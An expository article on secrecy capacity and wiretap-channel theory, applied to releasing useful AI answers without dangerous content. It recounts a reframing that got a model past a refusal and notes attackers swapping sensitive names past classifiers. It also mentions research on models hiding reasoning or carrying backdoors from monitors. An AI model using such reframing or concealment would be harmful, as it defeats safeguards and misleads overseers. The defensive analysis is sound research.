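# Secrecy capacity and the release of useful AI answers without dangerous information

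## What would it mean to inform one reader and not another?

In information theory, the mathematical study of communication, secrecy capacity is the highest rate at which a sender can reliably inform one receiver while an eavesdropper, who picks up some version of the same signal, learns almost nothing of the message. Aaron Wyner introduced it in 1975, and Imre Csiszár and János Körner extended it three years later. Related theory deals with publishing data while hiding a sensitive part of it. Both may be useful in AI safety. Language models give many answers that help the person who asked but could also help somebody do harm, and the companies that run the models would like to keep the answers useful without enabling that harm.

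Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give a harmless example of such a dual-use answer. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for things to say to make a coworker unhappy, it refused. They then said they suspected a coworker was planning to upset them, and asked what strategies to expect and how to spot them. The model listed patterns, such as undermining someone in front of others, with examples of how each one sounds. Anyone who wants to upset a coworker can get the same list by telling the second story.

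Three kinds of reader might see that list. The intended recipient is the woman who asked. If she was sincere, she can now recognise a public put-down and prepare for it. The second reader is an eavesdropper, someone the answer wasn't meant for, who may see it over her shoulder or in a stored chat log. If he is the coworker, he learns that she expects something and what she is watching for. The third is a misuser, who gets the list some months later and uses it as a script for tormenting a colleague. The misuser could be a stranger who received a forwarded copy, or the woman who asked, if she lied about her reasons or has since changed her mind.

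### Two problems

Keeping the list from the coworker is a problem of delivery. The woman should get all of it and he should get none, and the wording of the answer doesn't have to change. Secrecy capacity applies to this kind of problem, which information theorists model with the wiretap channel, in which the sender transmits a signal X, the recipient observes Y and the eavesdropper observes Z.

Keeping the list from serving as a script depends on its content, because the misuser holds the same text as an honest reader. Anything that must stay hidden from the misuser has to be left out, so the honest reader goes without it too. W denotes the useful fact, S the dangerous fact and A the released answer. In the coworker case, W is how to recognise and handle hurtful remarks and S is which remarks hurt, and the two overlap heavily. Medicine has more serious cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable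 5's biology safeguards* (2026) mentions that scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash in order to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Mattsson and colleagues built two small games that happen to separate the problems. In one, a defender and an attacker each search one of two places for a treasure. A player who alone picks the right place wins 1, and otherwise they split the prize. With no advice, each expects 1/2. If an AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she expects 3/4. If the AI tells both, each again expects 1/2, so the advice helps her only if the attacker doesn't get it too.

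The other game has four equally likely situations. Knowing the situation helps the defender in two of them and the attacker in the other two. Announcing the situation every time leaves the defender at 1/2. Announcing it only in the two situations where knowing it helps her raises her to 3/4. The attacker hears every announcement, so her gain comes from choosing what to announce. In both games one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which is seldom true of real questions, but the games show that the best remedy depends on the structure of the facts.

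A company can also leave the answer unchanged and restrict who receives it. Mattsson and colleagues list screening users, along with encrypting the advice for the defender, as ways to resolve the conflict between helping defenders and helping attackers. AI companies already do some screening. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a model released in two forms, with additional safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity on Claude Fable 5.1, the form for general use. Screening limits who gets an answer from the model, but it does little to limit who gets it later, because an approved researcher can forward the answer or have it stolen.

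### Measuring what a reader learns

To say that an eavesdropper learns "almost nothing" one needs a measure of learning, and information theory builds it from uncertainty. Let D be a quantity that takes the value d with probability p(d). Its entropy, in bits, is

H(D) = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair die has log₂ 6 or about 2.585 bits, and a coin with two heads has none.

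Conditional entropy, H(D|P), is the average uncertainty about D that remains for someone who knows P. If D is the roll of a die and P is whether the roll was odd or even, three equally likely faces remain, so H(D|P) is log₂ 3, about 1.585 bits. In the study of secret messages, this quantity is called the equivocation, and it measures how uncertain an eavesdropper still is about the message after intercepting the signal.

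Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(D;P) = H(D) − H(D|P).

For the die, I(D;P) is 2.585 − 1.585 = 1 bit, the information a listener gains about the roll from hearing "even". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give an equivalent form, H(D) + H(P) − H(D,P), where H(D,P) is the entropy of the pair. This form shows that the measure is symmetric, so P gives as much information about D as D gives about P. The notes also include the identity I(D;D) = H(D), which means that someone who sees the die learns everything about the roll.

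Two quantities are independent when knowing one doesn't change the odds on the other, as with two separate coin tosses. Their mutual information is then zero. Ideally, an answer A is independent of the dangerous fact S, so someone who reads A has no better chance of guessing S than someone who doesn't.

The data processing inequality is about what happens to information as people pass it on. If someone produces B from A, with no other access to S, then

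I(S;B) ≤ I(S;A).

Someone who has heard only "even" can repeat the word, translate it or study it for a year and still have no more than 1 bit about the roll of the die. The inequality matters for the later holder because a limit on I(S;A) at the moment of release also holds for every summary, translation and forwarded excerpt derived from A. A limit on what the eavesdropper gets from Z does not cover forwarding, because a recipient who forwards the message gives the eavesdropper all of it.

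The condition about other access to S is easy to overlook. If someone tosses two fair coins, S and K, and announces only whether they match, the announcement is independent of S. A listener who hears only the announcement has even odds of guessing S, but one who has also seen K can work it out. Side information is anything a reader already knows that bears on an answer, and it can turn a harmless announcement into a complete disclosure.

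These tools let us state both problems exactly. In the delivery problem, the recipient must recover the message M from Y with a very small chance of error, while I(M;Z) stays close to zero. In the content problem, everyone reads the same answer A, and the sender seeks an A that makes I(W;A) large and I(S;A) small. Applying these formulas to AI answers is an interpretation, and no theorem guarantees that it fits. Someone also has to choose the probabilities for a variable such as "which remarks hurt", since they are not given as they are for a die.

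### Unlimited and limited computing power

The two coins are also the smallest working example of encryption. If the sender and the recipient have both seen K beforehand, the sender can announce "match" or "no match" in public, and only the recipient learns S. The announcement alone contains no information about S, so an eavesdropper cannot work out S from it with any amount of computing power. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. Shannon (1945), in a memorandum on secrecy systems, asked whether someone could solve a system "given unlimited time".

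Such secrecy is expensive. Liang, Poor and Shamai (2008), in *Information Theoretic Security*, retrace Shannon's argument, which needs only entropies. Let K be a key chosen independently of the message M, and let E be the encrypted text. Key and message together determine E, so

H(K) + H(M) ≥ H(M,E) = H(E) + H(M|E).

Perfect secrecy means that the encrypted text E gives no information about the message M, so H(M|E) = H(M). It follows that the key K must satisfy H(K) ≥ H(E). The encrypted text must also have at least as much entropy as the message, because the recipient must be able to recover every message from it with the key. The key therefore needs at least as much entropy as the message. For example, to hide a thousand random bits, the sender and recipient must already share a key of at least that many random bits.

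Everyday encryption uses much shorter keys. The intercepted text contains enough information to identify the message, and the eavesdropper fails only because trying all the keys would take too long. This is called computational security, and it lasts until somebody finds a faster method or builds a better machine. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. HAWK had withstood two years of expert review. In about 60 hours, the model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that reduced the expected computation needed to break HAWK's small version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Nobody had put HAWK into use. In a joint statement in December, however, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet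 today. They said the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, pose no immediate threat to the public, and are not shared by the newer post-quantum standards.

Secrecy capacity is an information-theoretic concept and requires no shared key. As Liang and colleagues describe it, the sender exploits noise and the difference between what the recipient and the eavesdropper receive, and adds randomness to the signal. The more usual protection for an AI answer is an encrypted connection between the user and the company, which keeps most outsiders from reading the answer as long as its computational assumptions hold. Encryption doesn't protect against a user who intends misuse, because that person sees the decrypted answer like any other user.

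### What output filters do

To prevent misuse by the recipient, companies rely largely on training models to refuse and on output filters, which block or alter a model's answer before anyone sees it. Most filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that assign a score or a label to a text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes the usual arrangement of one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's response, and notes that harmful and harmless responses on subjects such as weapons or drugs share much of their vocabulary. The filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the answer together with its question, because attackers had learned to make models replace sensitive names with innocent ones. It estimates whether the exchange is harmful, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic trains its biology classifiers on written rules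 about which content to block. When one of them flags content, a less capable model takes over the request. The company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, then rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier in August 2026, which cut these handovers by about 85% in its tests. Requests that Anthropic considers dual-use, including toxicology and virology, still went to the weaker model.

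All these systems judge text, which is practical because a developer can collect thousands of examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, label them, and train a classifier on the labels. To calculate I(S;A), the developer would have to name the dangerous fact, estimate how likely each version of it seemed to the reader beforehand, and work out how the answer shifts those odds. The shift depends on the reader, since a sentence that gives a novice nothing usable may supply the one detail an expert lacked.

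The tests for such systems have the same limitation. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, object that current assessments test whether a response is permissible, although a reader can infer forbidden knowledge from permissible responses. The usual benchmarks for private data have a similar problem. According to *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), the judge in these benchmarks counts nothing as leaked if the model did not state the secret. That verdict is unreliable, because Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, partly recovered secrets from answers about other things.

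### Where the theory stands in AI research

Hardly anyone has applied secrecy capacity to AI answers, and no published work seems to compute one. The framework of Glukhov and colleagues comes closest, but it concerns what the person asking can infer, so it belongs to the content problem. Researchers have applied other parts of information theory to language models. *Covert Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (2026) adapts two coding techniques from the field to embed a message in a model's text while keeping the text statistically close to what the model would otherwise have written. One of them, channel resolvability, is also a standard way to prove secrecy against an eavesdropper.

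The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has a research agenda for this kind of mathematics, but it does not include secrecy capacity. UK AISI's *Information Theory and Cryptography* lists two problem areas. One is steganography and encoded reasoning, in which a model hides information inside innocent-looking text. The other is backdoors, harmful behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. Both concern what a model could conceal from the people who monitor it.

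## How can a message be sent in the open and kept from an eavesdropper?

Encryption keeps a message secret by giving the recipient a key that the eavesdropper lacks. In *The Wire-Tap Channel* (1975), Wyner showed that a sender can also keep a message secret without a key if the recipient gets a better signal than the eavesdropper. For example, a radio receiver in the same room as the transmitter picks up a stronger signal than one across the street. In Wyner's model, the transmitted signal X is a string of bits, and the eavesdropper's signal Z is the recipient's signal Y with further random errors.

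The eavesdropper knows how the sender encodes and how the recipient decodes. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman (1978), in *The Gaussian Wire-Tap Channel*, describe him as "kept ignorant solely by the greater noise" in what he receives.

The rate of a code is the number of message bits it delivers per bit sent. Wyner proved that for every rate below the secrecy capacity, there are codes that let the recipient recover the message almost without error, while the fraction of the message that the eavesdropper learns shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. No code can do both at a rate above the secrecy capacity.

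### One secret bit in twenty

Suppose the recipient gets every bit correctly, while the eavesdropper's channel flips each bit independently with probability 0.11. If the sender transmits a secret bit as it is, the eavesdropper reads it correctly 89% of the time. Sending it 20 times would be worse, because the eavesdropper could take a majority vote and would almost never be wrong.

Wyner's illustration encodes one secret bit in the parity of a 20-bit word, meaning whether the word contains an even or odd number of 1s. To send a 0, the sender picks at random one of the 524,288 words with even parity, and to send a 1, one of the 524,288 with odd parity. The recipient counts the 1s to recover the bit.

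The eavesdropper can count them too, but every flipped bit reverses the parity, so his count is right only if the number of flips is even. With a single bit he is right with probability 0.89 and wrong with probability 0.11, a gap of 0.78. Each further bit multiplies the gap by 0.78, and after 20 bits it has shrunk to about 0.007. The probability that he gets the parity wrong is therefore

(1 − 0.78²⁰)/2 ≈ 0.4965.

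The eavesdropper guesses wrong 49.65% of the time, compared with 50% if he tossed a coin. No other method would do better, because the sender chose with equal probability among all words of the right parity, so only the parity of Z gives any information about the secret. If the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, I(M;Z) is about 0.000035 bits.

The random choice is essential. If the sender always used twenty 0s for one message and nineteen 0s followed by a 1 for the other, the parities would still differ, but the eavesdropper could look at just the last bit and again be right 89% of the time.

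The scheme delivers one secret bit for every 20 bits sent, and making the word longer to improve secrecy lowers the rate further. It also fails if the recipient's own channel is noisy. If 5% of her bits arrive flipped, she gets the parity wrong about 44% of the time. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that a receiver can undo errors, but those bits help the eavesdropper as well. For this reason, Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy, in *Semantic Security for the Wiretap Channel*, call it a common misconception that one can design for secrecy first and add error correction afterwards.

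### Many words for each message

The parity scheme sorts all 20-bit words into two groups, one for each message. The general method uses more groups. The sender and the recipient publicly agree on a codebook of words and divide it into one group per message. To send a message, the sender transmits a random word from that message's group. The recipient finds the word in the codebook that fits what she received and notes which group it belongs to. The eavesdropper also has the codebook. According to *Quantifying Equivocation for Finite Blocklength Wiretap Codes* (2017), he obtains the message if his signal lets him rule out every group but one.

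Groups that are too small give poor secrecy. The eight three-bit words can be split into four pairs: 000 and 111, 001 and 110, 010 and 101, and 100 and 011. This code carries two secret bits for every three sent. An eavesdropper with an 11% error rate who picks the group of the word he received is right about 71% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing.

Goldfeld, Cuff and Permuter (2015), in *Semantic-Security Capacity for Wiretap Channels of Type II*, give a modern version of the argument for how large the groups must be. Let the codebook contain 2^(nR) groups of 2^(nR′) words, each n symbols long, so that R is the rate of the message and R′ the rate of the random choice. They fill the codebook with randomly generated words and impose two conditions:

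R′ > I(X;Z)

R + R′ < I(X;Y).

When R′ exceeds I(X;Z), each group has so many words that the signals the eavesdropper might receive from them overlap. His signal then has almost exactly the same probability distribution, that of plain noise, whatever the message is. The condition on R + R′ keeps the combined rate of the message and the random choice low enough for the recipient to identify the exact word. Together the conditions allow any message rate R below I(X;Y) − I(X;Z).

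Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman had reached the same rate by counting bits. Let J be the sender's random choice within the group. The rules of entropy give

H(M|Z) = H(M,J) − I(M,J;Z) − H(J|M,Z).

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, ignoring secrecy. The sender makes H(M,J), the total amount of information put into the signal, nearly n times the capacity of the recipient's channel. I(M,J;Z) cannot exceed n times the capacity of the eavesdropper's channel. The last term, H(J|M,Z), is close to zero if the rate of J is just below the eavesdropper's capacity, because someone who knew the message could then work out the random choice from Z. Subtracting these two terms from H(M,J) leaves at least about n times the difference between the two capacities, which is almost all of H(M).

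They also explain the idea in words. If the eavesdropper could determine the message, he could then determine the random choice too, and together these would be more information than his channel can carry. They call this a partial interpretation. It shows only that he cannot learn the entire message, whereas the equation shows that he learns almost none of it.

### How much secrecy the noise buys

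A channel that flips each bit with probability p has capacity 1 − h(p), where

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the entropy of a single flip. For the eavesdropper with an 11% error rate, h(0.11) is about 0.50, so his channel carries about 0.50 bits per bit sent. If the recipient's channel is noiseless and carries 1, the secrecy capacity is

1 − 0.50 = 0.50 secret bits per bit sent.

This is ten times the rate of the parity scheme. In a long transmission, about 500 of every 1,000 bits can carry the message while the other 500 are random.

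A sender who wants to go faster must give up some secrecy. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman restate Wyner's exact trade-off for this case: the rate, multiplied by the fraction of the message about which the eavesdropper stays uncertain, cannot exceed h(p). At the full rate of 1, with no random bits, he stays uncertain about half the message. The three-bit code, which has a rate of 2/3, leaves him uncertain about roughly 67% of the message, while the best possible code at that rate would leave him uncertain about 75%.

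If the recipient's channel also flips bits, with probability 0.05, its capacity falls to 1 − h(0.05), or about 0.71. The secrecy capacity becomes

h(0.11) − h(0.05) ≈ 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21.

In effect, about 214 of every 1,000 bits sent now carry the message, 500 are random and 286 are used to correct the recipient's errors. Mahdavifar and Vardy (2010) turned this division into a working design in *Achieving the Secrecy Capacity of Wiretap Channels Using Polar Codes*. Polar codes transform many uses of a noisy channel into the same number of artificial channels, nearly all of which are either almost perfect or almost useless. The sender puts random bits on the channels that are good for both the recipient and the eavesdropper, message bits on those good only for the recipient, and zeros on those bad for both.

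The same subtraction works for continuous signals. In the Gaussian channel, a standard model of radio, bell-shaped random noise is added to a signal of limited power P. If the noise has variance N₁ at the recipient and a larger variance N₂ at the eavesdropper, Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman's result is

secrecy capacity = ½ log₂(1 + P/N₁) − ½ log₂(1 + P/N₂).

With P = 15, N₁ = 1 and N₂ = 5, the recipient's channel carries 2 bits per use and the eavesdropper's carries 1, which leaves 1 secret bit. More power increases both rates, so the benefit levels off. In this example the secrecy capacity cannot exceed ½ log₂ 5, about 1.16 bits, at any power.

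Leung-Yan-Cheong and Hellman proved that the sender can replace the random half of such a transmission with a second message, so that the recipient gets both at full speed and the eavesdropper learns almost nothing about either one by itself. But if the eavesdropper learns one of the messages from another source, he may be able to work out the other.

### When the eavesdropper's signal is not simply worse

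In Wyner's model, the eavesdropper receives a noisier copy of what the recipient receives. Real channels can differ in kind, so that each listener catches things the other misses. Csiszár and Körner (1978) found the secrecy capacity for the general case:

secrecy capacity = max [I(V;Y) − I(V;Z)].

The maximum is over all ways of choosing an extra variable V and producing X from it such that V–X–(Y,Z) is a Markov chain, meaning that V affects what the two listeners receive only through the transmitted signal X.

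V lets the sender add noise deliberately. The sender encodes the message in V and then produces X from V by a random process, as if a second noisy channel came before the real one. This lowers the rate to the recipient, but it may lower the eavesdropper's rate more.

Suppose the recipient gets every bit, but with 11% of them flipped, while the eavesdropper loses 45% of the bits at random and reads the rest perfectly. The eavesdropper's channel can carry 0.55 bits per bit sent, and the recipient's only 0.50. If the sender encodes the message directly in X, the difference I(X;Y) − I(X;Z) is never above zero, however the sender chooses X. If the sender instead encodes it in V and randomly flips 15% of V's bits before transmission, the recipient's information falls to about 0.227 bits per bit sent and the eavesdropper's to about 0.215. The difference is now about 0.013, so the sender can communicate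 secretly at a very low rate even though the eavesdropper's channel has the higher capacity.

The search over V makes the formula hard to evaluate, and Mahdavifar and Vardy note that no simpler general expression is known. The formula simplifies when the recipient's channel is "less noisy", which means that I(V;Y) is at least I(V;Z) for every V. The sender then gains nothing from added noise. *On a special class of broadcast channels with confidential messages* (1997) proves that if both channels are also symmetric, treating all inputs alike as the bit-flipping channel does, the secrecy capacity is the difference of the two capacities. The same paper shows that a weaker advantage, in which I(X;Y) is at least I(X;Z) for every X, isn't enough for this result, so a higher capacity for the recipient doesn't by itself justify the subtraction. In some cases, no choice of V gives a positive difference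 and the secrecy capacity is zero.

### What counts as learning almost nothing

Wyner's proof bounds the information leaked per symbol. Researchers have since adopted stricter requirements, which Ibrahim, Rosenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Identification Under the Semantic Effective Secrecy Constraint*, set out side by side. Here Z stands for everything the eavesdropper receives over n uses of the channel. Weak secrecy, the requirement in Wyner's theorem, is that

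I(M;Z)/n → 0 as n grows.

Strong secrecy drops the division by n, so the total leakage must vanish:

I(M;Z) → 0.

Both definitions assume that every message is equally likely. Semantic secrecy requires the total leakage to vanish for every possible distribution of messages, including the worst one:

max I(M;Z) → 0, with the maximum over all distributions of M.

Weak secrecy permits large leaks. Suppose the number of bits a code exposes grows as the square root of the message's length, so that it exposes 1,000 bits of a million-bit message and 10,000 bits of a 100-million-bit message. The exposed share falls from 0.1% to 0.01% and keeps falling toward zero as messages get longer, so the code satisfies the definition even though the eavesdropper reads more and more bits. A thousand bits is enough for a sentence or several passwords. Mahdavifar and Vardy call such leakage "clearly unacceptable"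 and credit the cryptographer Ueli Maurer with the stronger condition.

Bellare, Tessaro and Vardy (2010), in *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel*, objected that even strong secrecy was too weak for applications because it assumes uniformly random messages. Real messages may be English text, exam scores from 0 to 100, or votes with only two possible values. Some information theorists had replied that people compress messages before sending them, which makes them look random. Bellare and colleagues answered that compression only relabels the messages and doesn't change their entropy, so a vote still has at most 1 bit of uncertainty. They also found it curious that Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy covered every distribution of messages, while later work on the wiretap channel did not.

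Bellare and colleagues gave an example in which assuming random messages hides a complete failure of secrecy. The sender transmits messages unencoded, and the eavesdropper's channel delivers a string of all 0s or all 1s perfectly and garbles everything else. If messages are 100 random bits, the chance of either string is 2 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the average leakage is negligible. But if the sender uses the two strings for "no" and "yes" in an election, the eavesdropper reads every vote. This channel is artificial, but they also constructed a failure for the ordinary bit-flipping channel.

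They proposed two replacements. One is mutual-information security, the worst-case condition given above. The other adapts semantic security, the standard that cryptographers use for encryption. The eavesdropper tries to compute some function f of the message, which might be the whole message, its first bit, or the parity of all its bits. His advantage is

Pr[he finds f(M) from Z] − Pr[he finds f(M) without Z],

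with the best possible strategy in each case. The code is secure if this advantage tends to zero for every function and every distribution of messages. Subtracting the second probability matters because some things are easy to guess anyway, such as the winner of a one-sided vote.

Bellare and colleagues proved that a coding scheme meets one of the two replacements exactly when it meets the other, even though one counts bits and the other counts successful guesses. Their proof uses a simpler test, in which the sender tosses a coin to choose between two messages that the eavesdropper knows, and the eavesdropper has to tell which was chosen. His distinguishing advantage is how much more often he is right than wrong. If the worst-case leakage is ε bits, this advantage is at most √(2ε).

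In the parity scheme, a leakage of 0.000035 bits limits the advantage to about 0.008, and the actual advantage is 0.007. The leakage is largest when the secret bit is uniform, meaning that both values are equally likely. The parity scheme is an example of a coset code, in which each group of words is a shifted copy of one basic group. *Finite-Length Empirical Comparison of Polar, PAC, and Invertible-Extractor Secrecy Codes* (2026) proves that uniform messages leak the most for coset codes on symmetric channels with binary input, so strong secrecy implies semantic secrecy for these codes.

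### What stronger secrecy costs

Stricter secrecy need not reduce the rate at which the sender can transmit. Tyagi and Vardy (2014), in *Universal Hashing for Information Theoretic Security*, note that the capacity is the same under weak and strong secrecy. Bellare and colleagues found that semantic secrecy also leaves the optimal rate unchanged for a broad class of channels that includes the symmetric ones. Tyagi and Vardy listed the general case as open, and Goldfeld and colleagues proved that the capacity under semantic secrecy is again the maximum of I(V;Y) − I(V;Z) for the standard wiretap channel with finitely many symbols and independent noise on each use.

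Part of the reason is that a code's designer can remove its bad messages. Goldfeld and colleagues describe a version of this argument, which starts from a code with strong secrecy and a low average error rate. Fewer than a third of its messages can have more than three times the average error rate, and fewer than a third can have more than three times the average exposure to the eavesdropper. Removing both groups leaves at least a third of the messages, all of them reliable and well hidden. If n is the number of bits sent, the rate falls by log₂ 3 divided by n, which is about 0.0016 bits per bit sent when n = 1,000.

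Goldfeld and colleagues' main result concerns a more dangerous eavesdropper, who can choose which symbols to read. He reads a fixed fraction α of them without error. The parity scheme works well against him when the recipient's channel is noiseless. Even if he reads 19 of the 20 bits, the missing one leaves both parities equally likely. Discarding bad messages doesn't work against him, because they may be different for each selection he could make. Goldfeld and colleagues proved instead that a randomly generated code is almost certain to work for all messages and all selections at once. The capacity is the same as if the symbols he reads were chosen at random, so over long transmissions his choice gives him no advantage. For binary signals and a noiseless recipient's channel, the capacity is 1 − α.

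These theorems show that good codes exist, but most of the proofs don't yield a usable code. The polar codes of Mahdavifar and Vardy are explicit and fast, and they reach the secrecy capacity for symmetric channels of Wyner's type with binary input. For the version with strong secrecy, however, Mahdavifar and Vardy could guarantee correct decoding only when the recipient's channel is noiseless.

Bellare and colleagues then built an efficient scheme with semantic secrecy, reliable decoding and the optimal rate. In the ideal case, with error rates of 5% and 11% and blocks of 1,000 bits, the sender takes 214 message bits and appends 500 random ones. The sender then multiplies the resulting 714-bit string by a random string called the seed, in a way the recipient can undo. An ordinary error-correcting code expands the product to 1,000 bits. The recipient corrects the errors, reverses the multiplication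 and keeps the first 214 bits. The sender transmits the seed only once, where the eavesdropper can see it, and reuses it for many blocks, so it adds few bits per block.

Those figures are limits that the scheme approaches only with very long blocks. With the settings in the proof, it cannot deliver any message bits at these error rates when blocks are 10,000 bits long. At a million bits, it delivers at most about 0.10 secret bits per bit sent, half the secrecy capacity of 0.21. The settings are extremely cautious, since they hold the eavesdropper's distinguishing advantage at that length below 2⁻⁹⁹⁰. A sender willing to accept 2⁻⁹⁰ could come much closer to capacity.

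## Which assumptions does the wiretap model make, and does an AI answer meet them?

The wiretap theorems assume that the sender's signal reaches the recipient in better condition than it reaches the eavesdropper, and that the sender knows how good the eavesdropper's channel is. They also assume that the sender can transmit words that look random, uses the channel many times, and knows which receiver is which, and that the eavesdropper only listens. An AI answer breaks most of these assumptions, but information theorists have worked out what is still possible under weaker versions of several of them. Applying the theorems to AI answers is an interpretation.

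### The recipient's advantage

Secrecy capacity comes from a difference between two channels, so it is zero when both readers receive the same signal. A chat answer is digital text, and a forwarded message or a stolen log reproduces it exactly. In wiretap-channel notation, Z = Y, so I(V;Y) − I(V;Z) is zero for every choice of V.

An encrypted connection gives the recipient an advantage, but a wiretap code then adds little. The code could help if an eavesdropper gets only part of the text. Suppose a company sends half of a coded document by email and half through another system, and an intruder has broken into only one. Under Goldfeld and colleagues' result for an eavesdropper who chooses what to read, the sender can protect a message about half as long as the transmission. This doesn't work against a misuser who is the recipient, because the recipient gets both halves.

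### An eavesdropper of unknown quality

The sender needs an upper limit on I(X;Z) to decide how many random bits to add. The earlier code sends 500 message bits and 500 random bits to the recipient over a noiseless channel, and is designed for an eavesdropper with an 11% error rate. If his error rate is really 5%, his channel carries about 714 bits. The random bits account for 500 of them, so he learns about 214 bits of the message. Bloch and Kliewer remark in *On Secure Communication with Constrained Randomization* (2012) that an eavesdropper has little incentive to help anyone measure his channel.

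A compound wiretap channel can represent the uncertainty as a list of possible channel pairs, one of which applies to the whole transmission. Bjelaković, Boche and Sommerfeld (2011), in *Capacity results for compound wiretap channels*, assume that the eavesdropper knows which pair applies. They prove that if the sender knows too, the secrecy capacity of the list is the smallest secrecy capacity of any pair on it. If the sender doesn't know, that value is still an upper limit, but the paper establishes only a lower bound and a formula that involves arbitrarily long blocks.

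One code can sometimes protect against every eavesdropper on a list, even if the sender does not know which one is listening. Suppose the recipient's channel is noiseless and the eavesdropper's error rate is 5%, 11% or 20%. A code built for 5% also works for the other two rates, because their signals are equivalent to the 5% signal with more errors added, and by the data processing inequality adding errors cannot reveal more. The secrecy capacity for this list is h(0.05), about 0.29. Adding an eavesdropper with an error rate of 0% reduces it to zero, and a developer whose answers may circulate freely has to include such an eavesdropper.

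In an arbitrarily varying wiretap channel, the conditions can change with every symbol, and a hostile jammer chooses them. Boche, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographic and Information-theoretic Security Capacities for General Arbitrarily Varying Wiretap Channels*, assume that the jammer knows the code and the eavesdropper knows what the jammer chose. Sometimes the jammer can stop all communication. For example, if the recipient receives the sum of two transmissions, the jammer can send another valid codeword, and the recipient can't tell which of the two came from the sender. The capacity is then zero unless the sender and the recipient share some randomness in advance. In all other cases, Boche and colleagues express the capacity as a limit as the block length grows, and no simpler formula is known.

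They also proved that these channels have the same capacity under strong secrecy, which assumes random messages, and semantic secrecy, which protects every message. The two capacities can differ in some more general systems, where the jammer's choice need not act symbol by symbol, and they constructed one whose capacity is positive under strong secrecy and zero under semantic secrecy. A gap between the two capacities can arise only if the number of choices available to the jammer grows doubly exponentially with the length n, roughly as 2 to the power 2^(an) for some positive a, and the gap cannot exceed a.

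A similar example of theirs concerns reliability. The jammer blocks 2^(an) of the 2^n possible words, chosen in advance. When a is below 1, a random word is almost never among them, so the capacity is 1 if the sender only needs a low average error rate. If every message has to get through, the capacity is 1 − a. The stricter kind of requirement suits AI answers better, because a misuser chooses what to ask about and has no reason to choose at random.

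Tighter limits on the adversary make practical codes possible. *Security for Adversarial Wiretap Channels* (Hänggi, Méndez Veiga and Wang, 2024) fixes how often each channel condition occurs and lets the adversary choose the order. It shows that an efficient scheme of the kind Bellare and colleagues built still reaches the secrecy capacity if the channel is strongly symmetric in every condition. Nobody has a comparable limit on the future readers of an AI answer.

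### Random words and readable text

A wiretap code hides the message by choosing at random among many words. Bloch and Kliewer asked what happens when random bits are scarce. For a recipient with a noiseless channel and an eavesdropper with an 11% error rate, the sender needs about 0.50 random bits per bit sent to reach the full secret rate of 0.50. By their formula, half as many random bits still allow a rate of about 0.32, using words in which only about 13% of the bits are 1s. As the supply of fresh randomness falls to zero, so does the secret rate, except on unusual channels such as one that gives the eavesdropper no information. A pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random number into a long string by a fixed rule, does not preserve the information-theoretic guarantee.

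Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get differently worded answers. This variation doesn't hide the advice, because every version contains it. A secrecy code needs codewords whose message is lost once a few symbols are wrong. In the parity scheme, changing one bit of the codeword reverses the message. English has nearly the opposite property, because most people can read a paragraph with several misprints.

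The closest theory to a demand for readable text deals with costs. Sreekumar, Bunin and colleagues (2020), in *The Secrecy Capacity of Cost-Constrained Wiretap Channels*, assign a cost to each symbol and limit the average cost of a transmission, as a battery limits a radio's power. For most channels, one can keep the usual capacity formula and search only among inputs within the limit. They proved that this is not enough for the wiretap channel, where the formula becomes

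secrecy capacity = max [I(V;Y|U) − I(V;Z|U)].

The extra variable U lets the sender alternate between two schemes, one over the limit and one under it, so that the average stays within the limit. U indicates which scheme is in use and carries no part of the message. Alternating sometimes achieves a higher secret rate than any single scheme within the limit.

This theorem doesn't cover readability, which depends on whole sentences and cannot be added up symbol by symbol. A company could instead send the answer as an unreadable codeword and have software at the recipient's end turn it back into English. But a company that controls the software at both ends can use ordinary encryption.

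### How long must the message be?

Secrecy capacity is a limit for ever-longer transmissions. Yang, Schaefer and Poor (2017), in *Wiretap Channels*, calculated what shorter ones lose. If the recipient's channel is noiseless and the eavesdropper's flips each bit with probability p, the best secret rate for n bits is approximately

h(p) − √(v/n) · Q⁻¹(δ/(1 − ε)), where v = p(1 − p) · (log₂((1 − p)/p))².

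Here ε is the permitted probability that the recipient gets the message wrong, and δ is the permitted leakage. The probability of any event involving the message and the eavesdropper's signal may differ by at most δ from what it would be if the two were independent. Q⁻¹(δ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability δ. It is about 3.09 when δ is one in a thousand.

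With p = 0.11, n = 400 and both limits at one in a thousand, the formula gives a rate of 0.35. The exact bounds place the rate between 0.34 and 0.36, so the sender can deliver roughly 140 secret bits, compared with the 200 implied by the secrecy capacity. The formula also gives a rate of about 0.21 for n = 100 and 0.47 for n = 10,000. Tightening the leakage limit to one in a million lowers the rate at n = 400 to about 0.28. When the recipient's channel is also noisy, there is generally a gap between the known upper and lower bounds.

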